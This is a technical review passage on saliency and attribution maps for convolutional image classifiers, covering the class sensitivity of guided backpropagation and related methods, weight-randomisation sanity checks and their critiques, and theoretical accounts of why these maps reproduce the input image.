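The standard of comparison probably matters more than the display. A plain-gradient picture is typically a fuzzy patch of speckle. If two classes give different speckle in the same patch, a viewer who looks at where the patch lies will find the pictures alike, but a pixel-by-pixel measure will find them very different. For two maps scaled to a mean of zero and a length of one, with correlation $\rho$, the $\ell_2$ distance is

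$$d = \sqrt{2 - 2\rho}$$

At $\rho = 0.99$ this gives 0.14, and at $\rho = 0$ it gives 1.41. Two unrelated patterns of speckle on the same dog would therefore be about as far apart as two uncorrelated maps that highlight different animals. This ambiguity may appear in *Mutual Information Preserving Back-propagation*. The caption to its maps of a dog and a cat describes the older methods, including the plain gradient, as giving nearly the same result for both labels, but the paper's distances place the plain gradient among the class-sensitive methods.

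The plain gradient also had a much larger distance than the other methods in Nie and colleagues' control, a VGG-16 with random weights. That network had learned nothing about cats or dogs, so a large distance alone doesn't show that the gradient locates evidence for a class.

The correlation between two classes' maps also depends on how signs and colour channels are handled. If the gradient for one class is exactly the negative of the gradient for another, summing the colour channels gives maps with a correlation of $-1$, while taking the largest absolute value, as Simonyan and colleagues did, gives identical maps with a correlation of $+1$. Rebuffi and colleagues summed the channels in one version of the plain gradient and found a negative correlation between the most and least probable classes, which they interpret as evidence that the network has learned opposing relationships between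 the two. Li and colleagues' positive value of 0.461 may come from a different way of combining the channels, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

On balance, the measurements contradict the claim that the plain gradient is as insensitive as guided backpropagation. But the gradient's maps for different classes can still overlap a good deal, and the change between them may be partly noise. Nobody seems to have applied the later measures to Mahendran and Vedaldi's AlexNet pictures, which would be the simplest way to find out how much of the disagreement comes from judging by eye.

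### Pictures of neurons and the search behind them

Suppose the nine photographs that most strongly activate a feature map all show dog faces, and their nine deconvnet pictures do too. If another unit with the same receptive field would have given much the same pictures, they add no evidence about what this feature map detects. The only evidence is that the search returned photographs of dogs, which the analyst knew before running the backward pass.

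The same doubt applies to the beds that Radford and colleagues found with guided backpropagation in a network trained on bedrooms, and to the rows of patterns that Springenberg and colleagues published for the middle layers of their network. These pictures may be correct, but their resemblance to the photographs isn't independent evidence that they are.

The best evidence that the picture depends on the chosen neuron is Zeiler and Fergus's feature map whose pictures highlighted the grass in the background. If the backward pass merely redrew whatever was prominent, we would expect it to emphasise the objects in front. Perhaps the deconvnet retains some selectivity at that depth, or perhaps grass has so many fine edges that it would stand out for any unit. Starting from a second feature map at the same position in the same photographs would help to decide between these explanations. This control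 takes only one extra backward pass per photograph, but published pictures of neurons rarely include it.

### Decision maps and the foreground object

A sharp outline of a cat in the map for "cat" is only weak evidence that the network relied on the right part of the image if the map for "bed" shows the same outline. Someone who sees only the "cat" map will probably take it as confirmation. Comparing guided backpropagation maps of the predicted and correct classes is also a poor way to investigate a mistake, because the maps hardly differ.

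A class-insensitive map can still contain information about the network. Mahendran and Vedaldi found that DeSaliNet and the plain gradient emphasise whatever foreground object the network detected in the forward pass, whichever class the backward pass starts from. When the backward pass started from the most active logit of a VGG network, these two methods picked out objects such as people's faces, while the deconvnet responded almost uniformly across the image. Mahendran and Vedaldi conclude that finding the foreground requires the forward masks, which only the deconvnet lacks.

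This explains how Simonyan and colleagues could use gradient maps to locate objects by class. In a photograph with one main object, a map of the foreground and a map of the correct class highlight the same place. The two differ only when the photograph contains several objects or the chosen class isn't in it.

Finding the foreground is useful in itself. Mahendran and Vedaldi tested how well the methods do it on 4,276 ImageNet photographs in which annotators had marked the foreground object. They made a map for the most active class in each photograph and passed it to GrabCut, an algorithm that starts from a rough guess and separates an object from its background. For comparison, they also gave GrabCut a Gaussian blob, a bright spot that is the same for every photograph. The table shows the share of pixels assigned correctly and the overlap, which is the area common to the predicted and true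 objects divided by the area that at least one of them covers.

| Rough guess given to GrabCut | Correct pixels, AlexNet | Overlap, AlexNet | Correct pixels, VGG-16 | Overlap, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 82.8% | 57.1% | 82.5% | 56.3% |
| DeSaliNet | 82.3% | 55.6% | 83.3% | 56.3% |
| Deconvnet | 75.9% | 48.3% | 76.5% | 48.2% |
| Gaussian blob (no network) | 79.0% | 46.3% | 79.0% | 46.3% |

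The plain gradient and DeSaliNet beat the blob by about ten percentage points in overlap. They came close to an earlier method that got 84.4% of pixels right and reached 57.3% overlap, but used much more supervision, including hand-drawn boxes on 60,000 images. The deconvnet was only about two points better than the blob in overlap and got fewer pixels right. Its pictures have clear edges, but they are little better than a blob at showing which edges belong to the main object.

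DeSaliNet's sharper pictures gave it no consistent advantage over the plain gradient. Mahendran and Vedaldi suspect that GrabCut works better with a diffuse map, because one concentrated on an object's outline can leave holes in the middle. Part of the overlap also comes from GrabCut itself, which is why even a blob reaches 46%.

For this task, insensitivity to the class can be an advantage. Only 215 of the 445 categories in the test were among the 1,000 that the networks had learned, so many of the objects had no logit of their own. A method that needed the correct class could not have been applied to them, but these methods could start from the closest learned class and still find the object.

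The same property makes the maps unreliable for checking what a decision was based on. If a classifier identifies wolves by the snow behind them, an explanation should highlight the snow. A method that tends to outline the foreground object may highlight the wolf instead, which would make the classifier appear to work as intended.

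## Does the picture change when the network's weights are randomised?

A network stores what it has learned in its weights, so replacing them with random numbers erases it. If the attribution map of a bird looks the same afterwards, the map can't depend on anything the network learned about birds. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) built two tests on this idea and concluded that guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM fail them.

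### Random weights and shuffled labels

In the first test, Adebayo and colleagues made a map for one photograph, replaced some or all of the network's weights with random values, made the map again and compared the two. In the cascading version, they started with the layer that computes the logits and worked down, randomising more of the network at each step until no learned layers were left. In the independent version, they randomised one layer at a time and kept the learned weights everywhere else.

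Their main network was Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier whose top five predictions include the correct class for 93.9% of test photographs. They randomised it in 17 blocks. They also trained a small convolutional network and a fully connected network on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothing). They drew the new weights from a narrow normal distribution centred on zero, and a uniform distribution gave the same results.

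In the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels of the two small collections, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled a 7, and trained new networks on them. Shuffling leaves no relationship between image and label to learn, but a network can still memorise the labels. These networks matched the shuffled labels on over 95% of their training images and did no better than guessing on new ones. If a map shows why an image belongs to its class, it should look different for a network that has only memorised labels than for one trained on the true labels.

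Adebayo and colleagues measured the similarity of two maps in four ways. The first two were Spearman rank correlations, which sort the pixels of each map by value and compare the two orders, once with signed values and once with absolute values. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of small patches. The fourth compares the directions of the edges in each part of the map. To calibrate the measures, they compared the gradient maps of 50 photographs with random noise. All four average scores were within 0.002 of zero, so a clearly positive score means that two maps share some structure.

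### Which maps changed

Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM showed no change on any of the networks when Adebayo and colleagues randomised the layers in a cascade, and almost none when they randomised single layers. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM did change, and count as passing. The paper plots the similarity scores as curves but gives no values for individual methods and no threshold for passing, so these verdicts are judgements based on the curves and the pictures.

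Grad-CAM passed less clearly than the verdict suggests. On Inception v3, its SSIM curve lies at the top with those of guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, so SSIM alone would not have separated it from these methods, which failed. Its SSIM may be high because Grad-CAM enlarges a coarse grid into a smooth heatmap, and two smooth heatmaps have many similar patches even if their bright regions differ.

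Pictures and scores also disagreed for Integrated Gradients and for the product of gradient and pixel values. The signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised, but the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks had been randomised. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) notes such disagreements in its review of the tests and counts only two methods as having fully passed.

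Guided backpropagation did somewhat better with shuffled labels than with random weights. Its maps changed visibly but still gave positive values to most of the digit, so a viewer could easily accept them as explanations. The plain gradient changed substantially, and the Grad-CAM maps became more disconnected.

Adebayo and colleagues took an Inception v4 network trained to estimate children's ages from X-rays of their bones and used guided backpropagation to explain its output for one X-ray. When they randomised all the weights and repeated the procedure, the new picture was virtually indistinguishable from the first. The outlines of the bones in the new picture could have misled a doctor into thinking that the network had learned to interpret X-rays, although randomising the weights had erased everything it had learned.

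### The comparison with an edge detector

An edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness with a fixed formula, using no network or training data. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output with attribution maps for three photographs. The maps from guided backpropagation and its variants resembled it most, both by eye and by SSIM, and had also changed least in the randomisation tests. An edge detector highlights a bird because the bird has an outline, but a viewer who expects the network to rely on the bird may take the highlighting as confirmation.

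A map that resembles the output of an edge detector may still be faithful, because the network may rely on edges. Only a test that changes the network can distinguish such a map from an unfaithful one that looks similar.

Adebayo and colleagues used a very small network to show how edges can appear without learning. It applies one filter at every position of a grey image, passes the results through ReLUs and adds them up. Take a row of pixels with the values 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 and the filter $(-1, 0, 1)$, which subtracts each pixel's left neighbour from its right neighbour. The four possible positions give 0, 1, 1 and 0, and the gradient of their sum is

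$$(0, -1, -1, 1, 1, 0)$$

The gradient is nonzero only around the step from dark to bright. Another filter would give other values, or respond only to steps in the opposite direction. But with any filter, all the ReLUs inside a uniform area are in the same state, so all the pixels there get the same value. Any pattern in the map must therefore come from the places where the image changes.

In this example, guided backpropagation and the plain gradient give the same map, because the signal passed back from the sum to each ReLU is 1 and the backward ReLU has nothing to remove. The two methods can differ only in a network where some of the signals passed back are negative, so the example doesn't explain why guided backpropagation failed and the plain gradient passed.

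### What a failed test shows

Suppose a map highlights a bird's beak. This is evidence that the network has learned to recognise the species by its beak only if a network that had not learned this would be less likely to produce the same map. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so if it produces the same map, the map is no evidence of what the trained network learned.

This is true even if the network does use the beak. The map is then correct, but nobody could know this from the map. Two maps may also differ in small details that depend on learning, but a viewer who has only the trained network's map can't tell which details those are.

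A map that fails the randomisation test can still contain information about the photograph or the arrangement of the network's layers. Adebayo and colleagues point out that untrained networks already represent images in useful ways, and that a map might reveal something about what the architecture contributes to this. Passing the test does not show that a map is right, since random noise would also pass.

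How far the maps are "independent of the weights" depends on which layers have been randomised. For most of the cascade, the lowest layers keep their learned weights, and every backward pass ends by going through them. A map that has changed little by this point is independent of the upper layers' weights but may depend heavily on those of the lower layers. An earlier workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), proposed this explanation, conjecturing that low-level features dominate the maps and that the architecture strongly shapes these features even when the weights are random.

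Only the last step of the cascade and the X-ray example test whether the picture is independent of all the weights. Adebayo and colleagues report no change there either, but this can only mean that the overall picture stayed the same. The final backward step builds the picture from the first layer's filters, so replacing them must change the details.

In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) randomised only the last layer of a network and found that the guided backpropagation maps stayed identical. This is a serious failure for explaining decisions, because the last layer turns the features into class scores, and a method that ignores it cannot explain why one class scored higher than another.

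### Does the deconvnet fail too?

Adebayo and colleagues did not test the deconvnet, and their result may not extend to it. The deconvnet doesn't use forward masks, so it could respond differently when the weights change.

Sixt and colleagues did include the deconvnet. They randomised VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small network from the last layer to the first, and compared the maps for 200 images using SSIM. Seven of the eight modified backpropagation methods they examined, including the deconvnet and guided backpropagation, gave maps that did not depend on the later layers' weights. Only DeepLIFT's maps did. It compares each activation with its value for a reference image and lets positive and negative contributions influence each other. The theory of Nie and colleagues also predicts that the deconvnet's pictures should change little when the weights are random, so its failure in this test has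 independent support.

### Objections to the similarity measures

The first objection answered the workshop paper, which had used only the rank correlation of absolute values. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note about*, a reply whose title continues with that of the workshop paper, showed that this measure can be high for unrelated maps. If many pixels are zero in both maps, they share the lowest ranks, and this agreement raises the correlation. Suppose a share $p$ of the pixels is zero in both maps and the other values are unrelated positive numbers. In a large image, the rank correlation is then

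$$\rho = \frac{3p}{3p + (1-p)^2}$$

At $p = 0.5$ the formula gives 0.86. This fits Sundararajan and Taly's simulation, where half the pixels were enough for a correlation above 0.8. Nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image is black, and Integrated Gradients with a black reference image always assigns zero to black pixels. At $p = 0.8$ the formula gives 0.98.

Sundararajan and Taly repeated the test with Integrated Gradients on 50 MNIST images. When they left out the black pixels, randomising the output layer reduced the correlation to about 0.4. Even this remaining correlation had little to do with learning, because Integrated Gradients multiplies by the pixel values, and two random vectors multiplied by the same image had an average correlation of 0.42. When the researchers kept the signs, the correlation fell to zero.

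They cautioned that this did not make the methods trustworthy, and it does little to defend guided backpropagation, which doesn't multiply by the pixel values, so black pixels need not have zeros in its maps. The later paper also added measures that keep the signs, including SSIM, and guided backpropagation still had one of the highest curves on Inception v3.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, raise an objection that concerns the methods that pass. SSIM contains the factor

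$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of two matching patches, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance and $C_2$ is a small constant. If the maps are noisy, the covariance is near zero and so is the score, whatever happened to the network. The gradients of deep ReLU networks behave much like noise. The plain gradient may therefore owe part of its good result to noise, and a low SSIM can't show that one method is more faithful than another.

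This weakens the case for the plain gradient without strengthening the case for guided backpropagation, because noise can explain why two maps differ but not why they stay the same after the network's weights are randomised.

### How much should a faithful map change?

Binder and colleagues also argue that randomising a network from the top leaves much of the network unchanged, so even a faithful map should keep some of its structure. The network can be written as $g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ is the lower layers that keep their weights and $g$ is the randomised layers above. If $\phi$ does not respond to a pixel, $g(\phi(x))$ can't either, whatever the weights in $g$, so a faithful map has to leave that pixel blank before and after randomisation. In VGG-16 with random weights above layer 12, LRP maps still gave little relevance to a lake surface or a lawn, and continued to mark faces and the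 outline of a fish.

Strong activations also tend to remain important. Suppose two equally large groups of units feed into one unit above through random weights centred on zero, and every activation in the first group is at least five times as large as any in the second. When the first group's total contribution is positive, the second group's is larger in at most about 6% of cases. The strongly activated parts of a photograph will therefore probably still dominate the output, even though the output has become meaningless.

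Skip connections preserve still more of the signal. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of ResNet-34, the shortcut carried the signal past that layer, so the logits before and after were clearly correlated. Because the output was partly preserved, a map that changed completely would have been wrong.

Given these arguments, similarity should not be expected to fall to zero halfway through a cascade. The arguments explain much less about a fully randomised network, which has no learned lower layers left to preserve anything. They also explain why the same broad regions stand out, but guided backpropagation produced a stronger similarity, with nearly identical pictures. Binder and colleagues accept that changing the weights should change the explanation. They would keep the test as a yes-or-no check of whether randomisation has any effect, but they object to using its scores to rank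 the methods that pass.

Their criticism arose from a test in which guided backpropagation clearly beat the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients. They blurred the 30 regions with the highest attribution values and measured how far the class score fell. The two results are compatible, because blurring the main object usually lowers the score of the correct class, and guided backpropagation tends to highlight that object whichever class it starts from.

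### Does the result depend on the task?

On a typical MNIST image, the digit is the only thing to highlight, so maps from a random network and a trained network may both correctly show it. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the similarity between the maps may result from the task rather than a defect in the method. ImageNet photographs have a similar problem, since most show one central object.

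In causal terms, the task is a confounder: it determines both what the trained network learns and which images the researcher uses for the test. Yona and Greenfeld therefore propose to compare the maps over several tasks. With $S(x; M_t)$ for the map of image $x$ from a network trained on task $t$, and $S(x; M')$ for the map from a random network, the effect of training is

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\big)\, P(T = t \mid X = x)$$

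In the original test, this sum includes only ordinary tasks. Yona and Greenfeld added tasks in which a trained network should use only part of the image.

In the simplest experiment, a network learned to distinguish intact digits from digits with the bottom half deleted. For an intact digit, its guided backpropagation map clearly differed from that of a network with random weights. In another experiment, each digit had a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing added to it. One network learned to identify the addition and another learned to identify the digit. Both reached 99% accuracy, and in the published examples the maps highlighted whichever object the network had to identify.

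The most realistic task used pairs of small ImageNet pictures placed side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon. The classes were split into two groups, and the label depended only on the picture from the first group, here the espresso. After additional training on this task, a ResNet-18 classified about 77% of the test pairs correctly. Its guided backpropagation map for the example pair highlighted only the espresso, while the maps of a random network and of a network without the additional training highlighted both pictures. Plain gradient maps showed the same pattern, so Yona and Greenfeld see no reason to prefer the plain gradient to guided backpropagation on the basis of the randomisation test.

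These experiments refute the claim that guided backpropagation never depends on the weights. The evidence is example pictures without average scores, but one clear counterexample is enough. The maps remain uninformative in the cases where they failed the original test. For an ordinary photograph of one object, an untrained network would have produced the same picture, so the picture can't be used to find out what the trained network learned.

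Yona and Greenfeld's results also do not contradict the maps' lack of class sensitivity. Training on a new task changes the forward masks, whereas choosing another class in the same network changes only the starting signal. A network that has learned to ignore the baboon may have fewer active units for that part of the image, so less of the backward signal reaches it. If so, the map for "acorn" should highlight the espresso just as the map for "espresso" does. Starting from the "acorn" logit would easily test this, but Yona and Greenfeld show only maps for the predicted or true label.

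### Object detectors

An object detector draws a box around each object in a photograph and assigns the object a class. Its output units give the box's coordinates as well as class scores, and a backward pass can start from any of them. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues, 2023) applied the weight test to three detectors. It tested guided backpropagation, Integrated Gradients and a version of each that averages the maps of several noisy copies of the image.

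They judged 15 randomly chosen detections by six visual criteria, such as whether the map from the random network looked like the output of an edge detector or contained artefacts. The highest possible score was 7.

| Detector | Guided backpropagation | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD512 | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 5 |

Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that the result depends more on the detector than on the explanation method, but this is misleading for guided backpropagation. They note that EfficientDet-D0 contains no ReLUs, so guided backpropagation works like the plain gradient there, and its top score is really the plain gradient's. On the two detectors where the backward ReLU could act, the method either resembled an edge detector once the weights were random or produced a checkerboard pattern unrelated to the objects. This pattern raised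 the SSIM between the maps of the trained and random Faster R-CNN.

They ran the label test on only one type of detector, an SSD trained on sonar images of underwater rubbish. Every method's maps changed, though for some objects only in texture and intensity. They did not run the label test on EfficientDet-D0, so their statement that only this detector passes both tests goes beyond their experiments.

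### How later work uses the result

Recent papers mostly treat the failure as established and look for its cause. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) says that randomising a network's weights can change its decisions drastically while barely changing the pictures from modified backpropagation. It interprets the maps as showing which input information the network used rather than how much each input mattered. It also notes that such methods have helped detect spurious correlations, which would be hard to explain if their maps never depended on learning. Yona and Greenfeld's pairs of pictures suggest one way both observations could be true. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists failed sanity checks among the common problems of attribution methods and traces such problems to each method's mathematical assumptions.

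The test would be equally useful as a control in applied work, and it takes little effort there. Ragonesi and colleagues, for example, used Guided Grad-CAM to rank electrocardiogram leads by importance, and lead V2 came first. Repeating the ranking with random weights would show whether V2 came first because of what the network had learned or because of the signals themselves.

### Has anyone tried it with a hidden unit?

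All the weight tests described above start from the network's output. No published version seems to start from a single hidden unit.

Sixt and colleagues come closest in one respect, because in one measurement they replaced the backward signal at a hidden layer with a random vector and carried it down to the pixels. This tests whether the result depends on the starting signal, but the network keeps its learned weights. Radford and colleagues did compare learned and random filters for hidden units. They found that recognisable structure was lost with random filters, which seems to contradict Adebayo and colleagues. But the photographs probably differed between the two sets of filters, so the comparison can't settle the question.

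The cascade would need a different design for a hidden unit. The backward pass starts at the unit, so randomising the layers above it would leave any method's map unchanged. The test would have to begin with the unit's own filter and continue downwards. A new random filter may also leave the unit inactive. This happens about half the time if the weights are drawn from a distribution symmetric around zero and the unit has no bias. The researcher would have to draw new filters until the unit responded to the same photograph, because a different photograph would itself change the map.

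In the first layer, the picture would certainly change, since it consists of the unit's own filter. Mahendran and Vedaldi found that different units in deep layers give nearly the same picture, which suggests that a random filter there would give much the same picture as the learned one.

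## Why would the backward pass redraw the image?

Guided backpropagation produces nearly the same picture whichever class it starts from, and even when the upper layers have random weights. Nie and colleagues explain both facts by claiming that the method approximately copies the input image. They prove this for a small untrained network and argue that a trained network copies selected parts of the image.

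### How random filters add up to the image

The network in the proof has one convolutional layer with $N$ filters, a ReLU, and a fully connected layer that computes the logits. All its weights are independent random numbers from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $c$. Let $y_j$ be the $j$-th patch of the photograph, $w_i$ the $i$-th filter, and $V_{ij}$ the weight between the unit for that filter and patch and the chosen logit. The guided backpropagation map is then

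$$s = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_j D_j^T \sum_{i=1}^{N} \max(V_{ij}, 0)\; w_i\,[\,w_i \cdot y_j > 0\,]$$

Here $D_j^T$ puts the result for each patch back in its place in the image, and $Z$ sets the overall brightness. The plain gradient uses $V_{ij}$ in place of $\max(V_{ij}, 0)$. The deconvnet keeps the backward ReLU but drops the forward mask, which is the term in brackets.

The mask keeps only the filters that responded to the patch, and these resemble the patch on average even though they are untrained. Suppose a patch has two pixels with values $(1, 0)$, and eight filters of length 1 point in eight evenly spaced directions. Three of them respond: $(1, 0)$, $(0.71, 0.71)$ and $(0.71, -0.71)$. Their sum is $(2.41, 0)$, which points in the same direction as the patch.

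For normally distributed filters, split each filter into a part along the patch and a part at right angles to it. The mask depends only on the part along the patch, so the part at right angles is positive as often as negative and averages to zero. The part along the patch is a normal variable whose negative values the mask sets to zero, and its mean is $c/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about $0.4c$. This gives

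$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,w\,[\,w \cdot y > 0\,]\,\big] = \frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{y}{\lVert y \rVert}$$

This average is over all the filters, with the masked ones counted as zero. Half of the filters respond, so the average over those alone is twice as large.

The backward ReLU gives each filter a nonnegative weight, whose mean is also $c/\sqrt{2\pi}$. These weights are independent of the filters, so the two averages multiply, and each patch receives a positive multiple of itself. When the backward pass puts the patches back in place and adds up the overlaps, the photograph reappears. The result does not depend on which logit was chosen, because the random weights of every logit have the same average.

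To get an exact copy, Nie and colleagues also assume that all patches have the same length $\lVert y \rVert$. Patches of a real photograph differ in length, and the formula divides each one by its own length, which removes differences in brightness between flat areas. For example, a row of pixels might have the value 0.2 for a long stretch and then 0.8 for another. With patches of three pixels, and leaving out the constants, the formula gives 1.73 for pixels far from the step on both sides, 0.99 for the last dark pixel and 2.22 for the first bright one. So even in this idealised network the copy preserves outlines better than brightness, which may partly explain why the maps look like the output of an edge detector.

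### Why the other methods give noise, and why small filters matter

The plain gradient keeps the negative weights $V_{ij}$, so the filters that resemble the patch are added and subtracted equally often and cancel on average. The deconvnet's weights are all positive or zero, but without the forward mask the filters average to zero. Nie and colleagues prove that both maps approach Gaussian noise as the number of filters grows. The deconvnet result is expected because the network has no pooling.

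They checked the theorems with a photograph of a tabby cat and a random network of 256 filters, each covering 7 by 7 pixels in three colours. The cat was recognisable only in the guided backpropagation map.

The copy is good only if there are enough filters to average over. For filters with $p$ weights and an error of $\varepsilon$, the required number is at most of the order of $p/\varepsilon^2$. A 3 by 3 filter over three colours has 27 weights, so an error of 0.1 requires at most a few thousand filters. This bound is loose. For the 147-weight filters in the cat experiment, it is almost 15,000 at the same error, yet 256 filters gave a recognisable picture.

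In a fully connected network, each hidden unit has 150,528 weights for a 224 by 224 pixel photograph, and the same formula gives about 15 million hidden units. With 4,096 hidden units, Nie and colleagues got only noise from all three methods. Even after they shrank the photograph to 64 by 64 pixels and used 70,000 hidden units, guided backpropagation produced a worse picture than it did for a convolutional network with 64 filters. The sharp pictures therefore need small filters as well as the backward ReLU.

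### Max pooling and further layers

Max pooling gives the deconvnet a substitute for the forward mask. The pooling layer comes after the ReLU, so the maximum of a region is positive unless every unit in it was inactive. The switches therefore send the signal mostly to units that responded to the photograph. When Nie and colleagues added max pooling to the random network, the deconvnet's map changed from noise to a recognisable cat, while the other two maps stayed as they were.

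The switches match the mask imperfectly. A region where no unit responded still has a switch, and an active unit that isn't the maximum gets no signal. Adding filters doesn't remove these mismatches, so the deconvnet never copies the image exactly. Nie and colleagues suggest that this causes the texture-like patterns in its pictures.

Extra layers change little in a random network. When the backward signal from a logit reaches the first convolutional layer, its values are again approximately independent and normally distributed with mean zero. The last backward ReLU removes the negative values, and the first layer's filters add up to the image as before. In a random VGG-16, guided backpropagation and the deconvnet both reproduced fine details of the photograph.

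The argument also applies when the backward pass starts from a hidden unit above the first layer instead of a logit. A first-layer unit involves no averaging, but in a random network a second-layer unit already sends positive and negative signals to many filters at each position. After the backward ReLU, these signals should add up to a rough copy of the image within the unit's receptive field. Nie and colleagues did not test this, though it would agree with Mahendran and Vedaldi's finding that different deep units give nearly the same picture.

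### What changes after training

Trained filters don't point in all directions equally, so some patches excite none of them. Nie and colleagues call the regions of patch space where these patches lie "dead zones". For example, first-layer filters mostly respond to edges, so a patch of plain sky may be left out of the map. Higher layers remove more patches, and the map becomes a partial copy of the photograph.

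They explain the lack of class sensitivity through the hidden units of fc1, VGG-16's first fully connected layer. If every fc1 unit gives approximately the same map $F(x)$, then the map for any class is a sum of copies of $F(x)$ with nonnegative weights, which is $F(x)$ again after rescaling.

Their evidence for the assumption is weak. They show that the weights of two fc1 units have similar bell-shaped histograms. But a histogram doesn't record which input each weight belongs to, so the weights $(3, 1)$ and $(1, 3)$ have the same histogram even though they produce different maps. The conclusion may well be right, since the maps for different logits do look alike, and that similarity supports it more than the histograms do.

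In a better experiment, Nie and colleagues loaded a VGG-16's trained weights up to a certain layer and left the rest random. As they extended the trained part to the fifth block of convolutional layers, guided backpropagation removed more of the background. Loading trained weights above that block made almost no difference. They also randomised single layers in an otherwise trained network. The picture was blurry when they randomised the first layer, clean but full of background when they randomised one in the third block, and clean without background when they randomised one in the fifth.

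Adebayo and colleagues reported that guided backpropagation maps don't change even when the lowest layers are randomized, which conflicts with the blurry picture. Sixt and colleagues later confirmed that a bug in that group's implementation had kept the guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps identical for the early layers, so the maps do depend on the lower layers' weights.

Nie and colleagues go too far when they conclude that the two methods are in principle unrelated to the network's decisions. Their own comparison with a simple edge detector shows that guided backpropagation also drops some of the background, and the partly trained networks show that learned weights control what it drops. The network can only base its decision on what gets through the convolutional layers, so a map of what gets through is somewhat relevant to the decision, although it can't show which of the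 surviving parts favoured one class over another.

### How repeated multiplication loses the starting signal

Sixt and colleagues offer a second explanation, which is more about the starting signal than the content of the picture. They begin with a family of methods, including a common form of LRP, that keep only the positive contributions at each layer. The backward pass therefore multiplies the signal by a series of matrices with no negative entries.

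Suppose every layer multiplies the signal by the matrix

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

and compare two starting signals that have nothing in common. The cosine of the angle between them is 0 if they are at right angles and 1 if they point in the same direction.

| Steps | Signal from $(1, 0)$ | Signal from $(0, 1)$ | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $(1, 0)$ | $(0, 1)$ | 0 |
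| 1 | $(2, 1)$ | $(1, 2)$ | 0.8 |
| 2 | $(5, 4)$ | $(4, 5)$ | 0.976 |
| 3 | $(14, 13)$ | $(13, 14)$ | 0.997 |

Each step triples the sum of a signal's two values but leaves their difference at 1 or −1. After three steps the sum is 27, so the difference, the only trace of the starting signal, hardly affects the signal's direction.

Sixt and colleagues prove that a product of non-negative matrices generally approaches a matrix of rank one, which has the form $c\,\gamma^T$. Multiplying it by any starting signal $v$ gives $c\,(\gamma \cdot v)$, so $v$ determines only the length of the result, and rescaling the picture removes that too. The product approaches rank one because each new matrix forms positive mixtures of the columns it acts on. These mixtures lie inside the cone that the columns span, and the cone narrows with every step.

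The theorem requires the sequence of matrices to approach a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are at right angles. The identity matrix, for example, breaks the second condition and preserves every starting signal. Fully connected layers meet the conditions. Convolutions with filters of 1 by 1 pixel don't mix positions, so the signals converge separately at each position. Larger overlapping filters fall between fully connected layers and 1 by 1 convolutions.

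To measure the effect in real networks, Sixt and colleagues started two random signals at the same layer, sent both backwards and recorded the cosine similarity between them at each layer they reached. They call this measure cosine similarity convergence. They tested VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a network with six weight layers, using 200 images with five random signals each. For convolutional layers, they compared the signals position by position.

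All the modified backpropagation methods that Sixt and colleagues tested reached a cosine of at least 0.99, except DeepLIFT and one version of LRP. That version gives negative contributions a large weight, and it converged less strongly on VGG-16. Positive-only LRP was among the fastest to converge, and its median cosine exceeded 0.999999 even in the small network. The gradient-based version of LRP did not converge. DeepLIFT also converged once they kept its positive and negative signals from affecting each other.

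### Does this cover a backward ReLU?

The theorem doesn't apply to guided backpropagation or the deconvnet. Both methods remove negative signals but keep negative weights, so their matrices contain entries of both signs. Sixt and colleagues describe the result as "a different failure" and refer to Nie and colleagues for the theory. The evidence that the two methods converge therefore comes from measurement, not from the rank-one argument.

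Small examples show why no equally simple theorem is available. Take

$$B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad C = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the starting signals $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. Repeated multiplication by $B$ keeps them at right angles forever. With a ReLU after each multiplication, they become $(1, 1)$ and $(0, 1)$ after one step and $(0, 2)$ and $(0, 1)$ after two, so they now point in the same direction. With $C$ and a ReLU, on the other hand, both signals return unchanged at every step. Whether a backward ReLU erases the starting signal depends on the weights.

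For wide layers with random normal weights, the average effect of a ReLU is known. If two signals have the cosine $\rho$ before a layer, then after multiplication and ReLU it is

$$\rho' = \frac{1}{\pi}\Big(\sqrt{1 - \rho^2} + \rho\,(\pi - \arccos \rho)\Big)$$

Two signals at right angles reach a cosine similarity of 0.32 after one layer, 0.49 after two and 0.87 after ten. They converge much more slowly than signals passed through non-negative matrices. In a simulation by Sixt and colleagues with layer sizes like VGG-16's, signals passed through non-negative matrices became indistinguishable from a single direction after seven steps.

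In a random network, the backward ReLU makes any two signals partly alike by the first layer, because two signals without negative values always share a component that weights all filters equally. Under Nie and colleagues' averaging, the masked filters turn this shared component into the image patch, while the parts in which the signals differ tend to cancel. Two classes can therefore produce almost the same picture even if their signals were only moderately similar.

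### Weights that cancel a distraction

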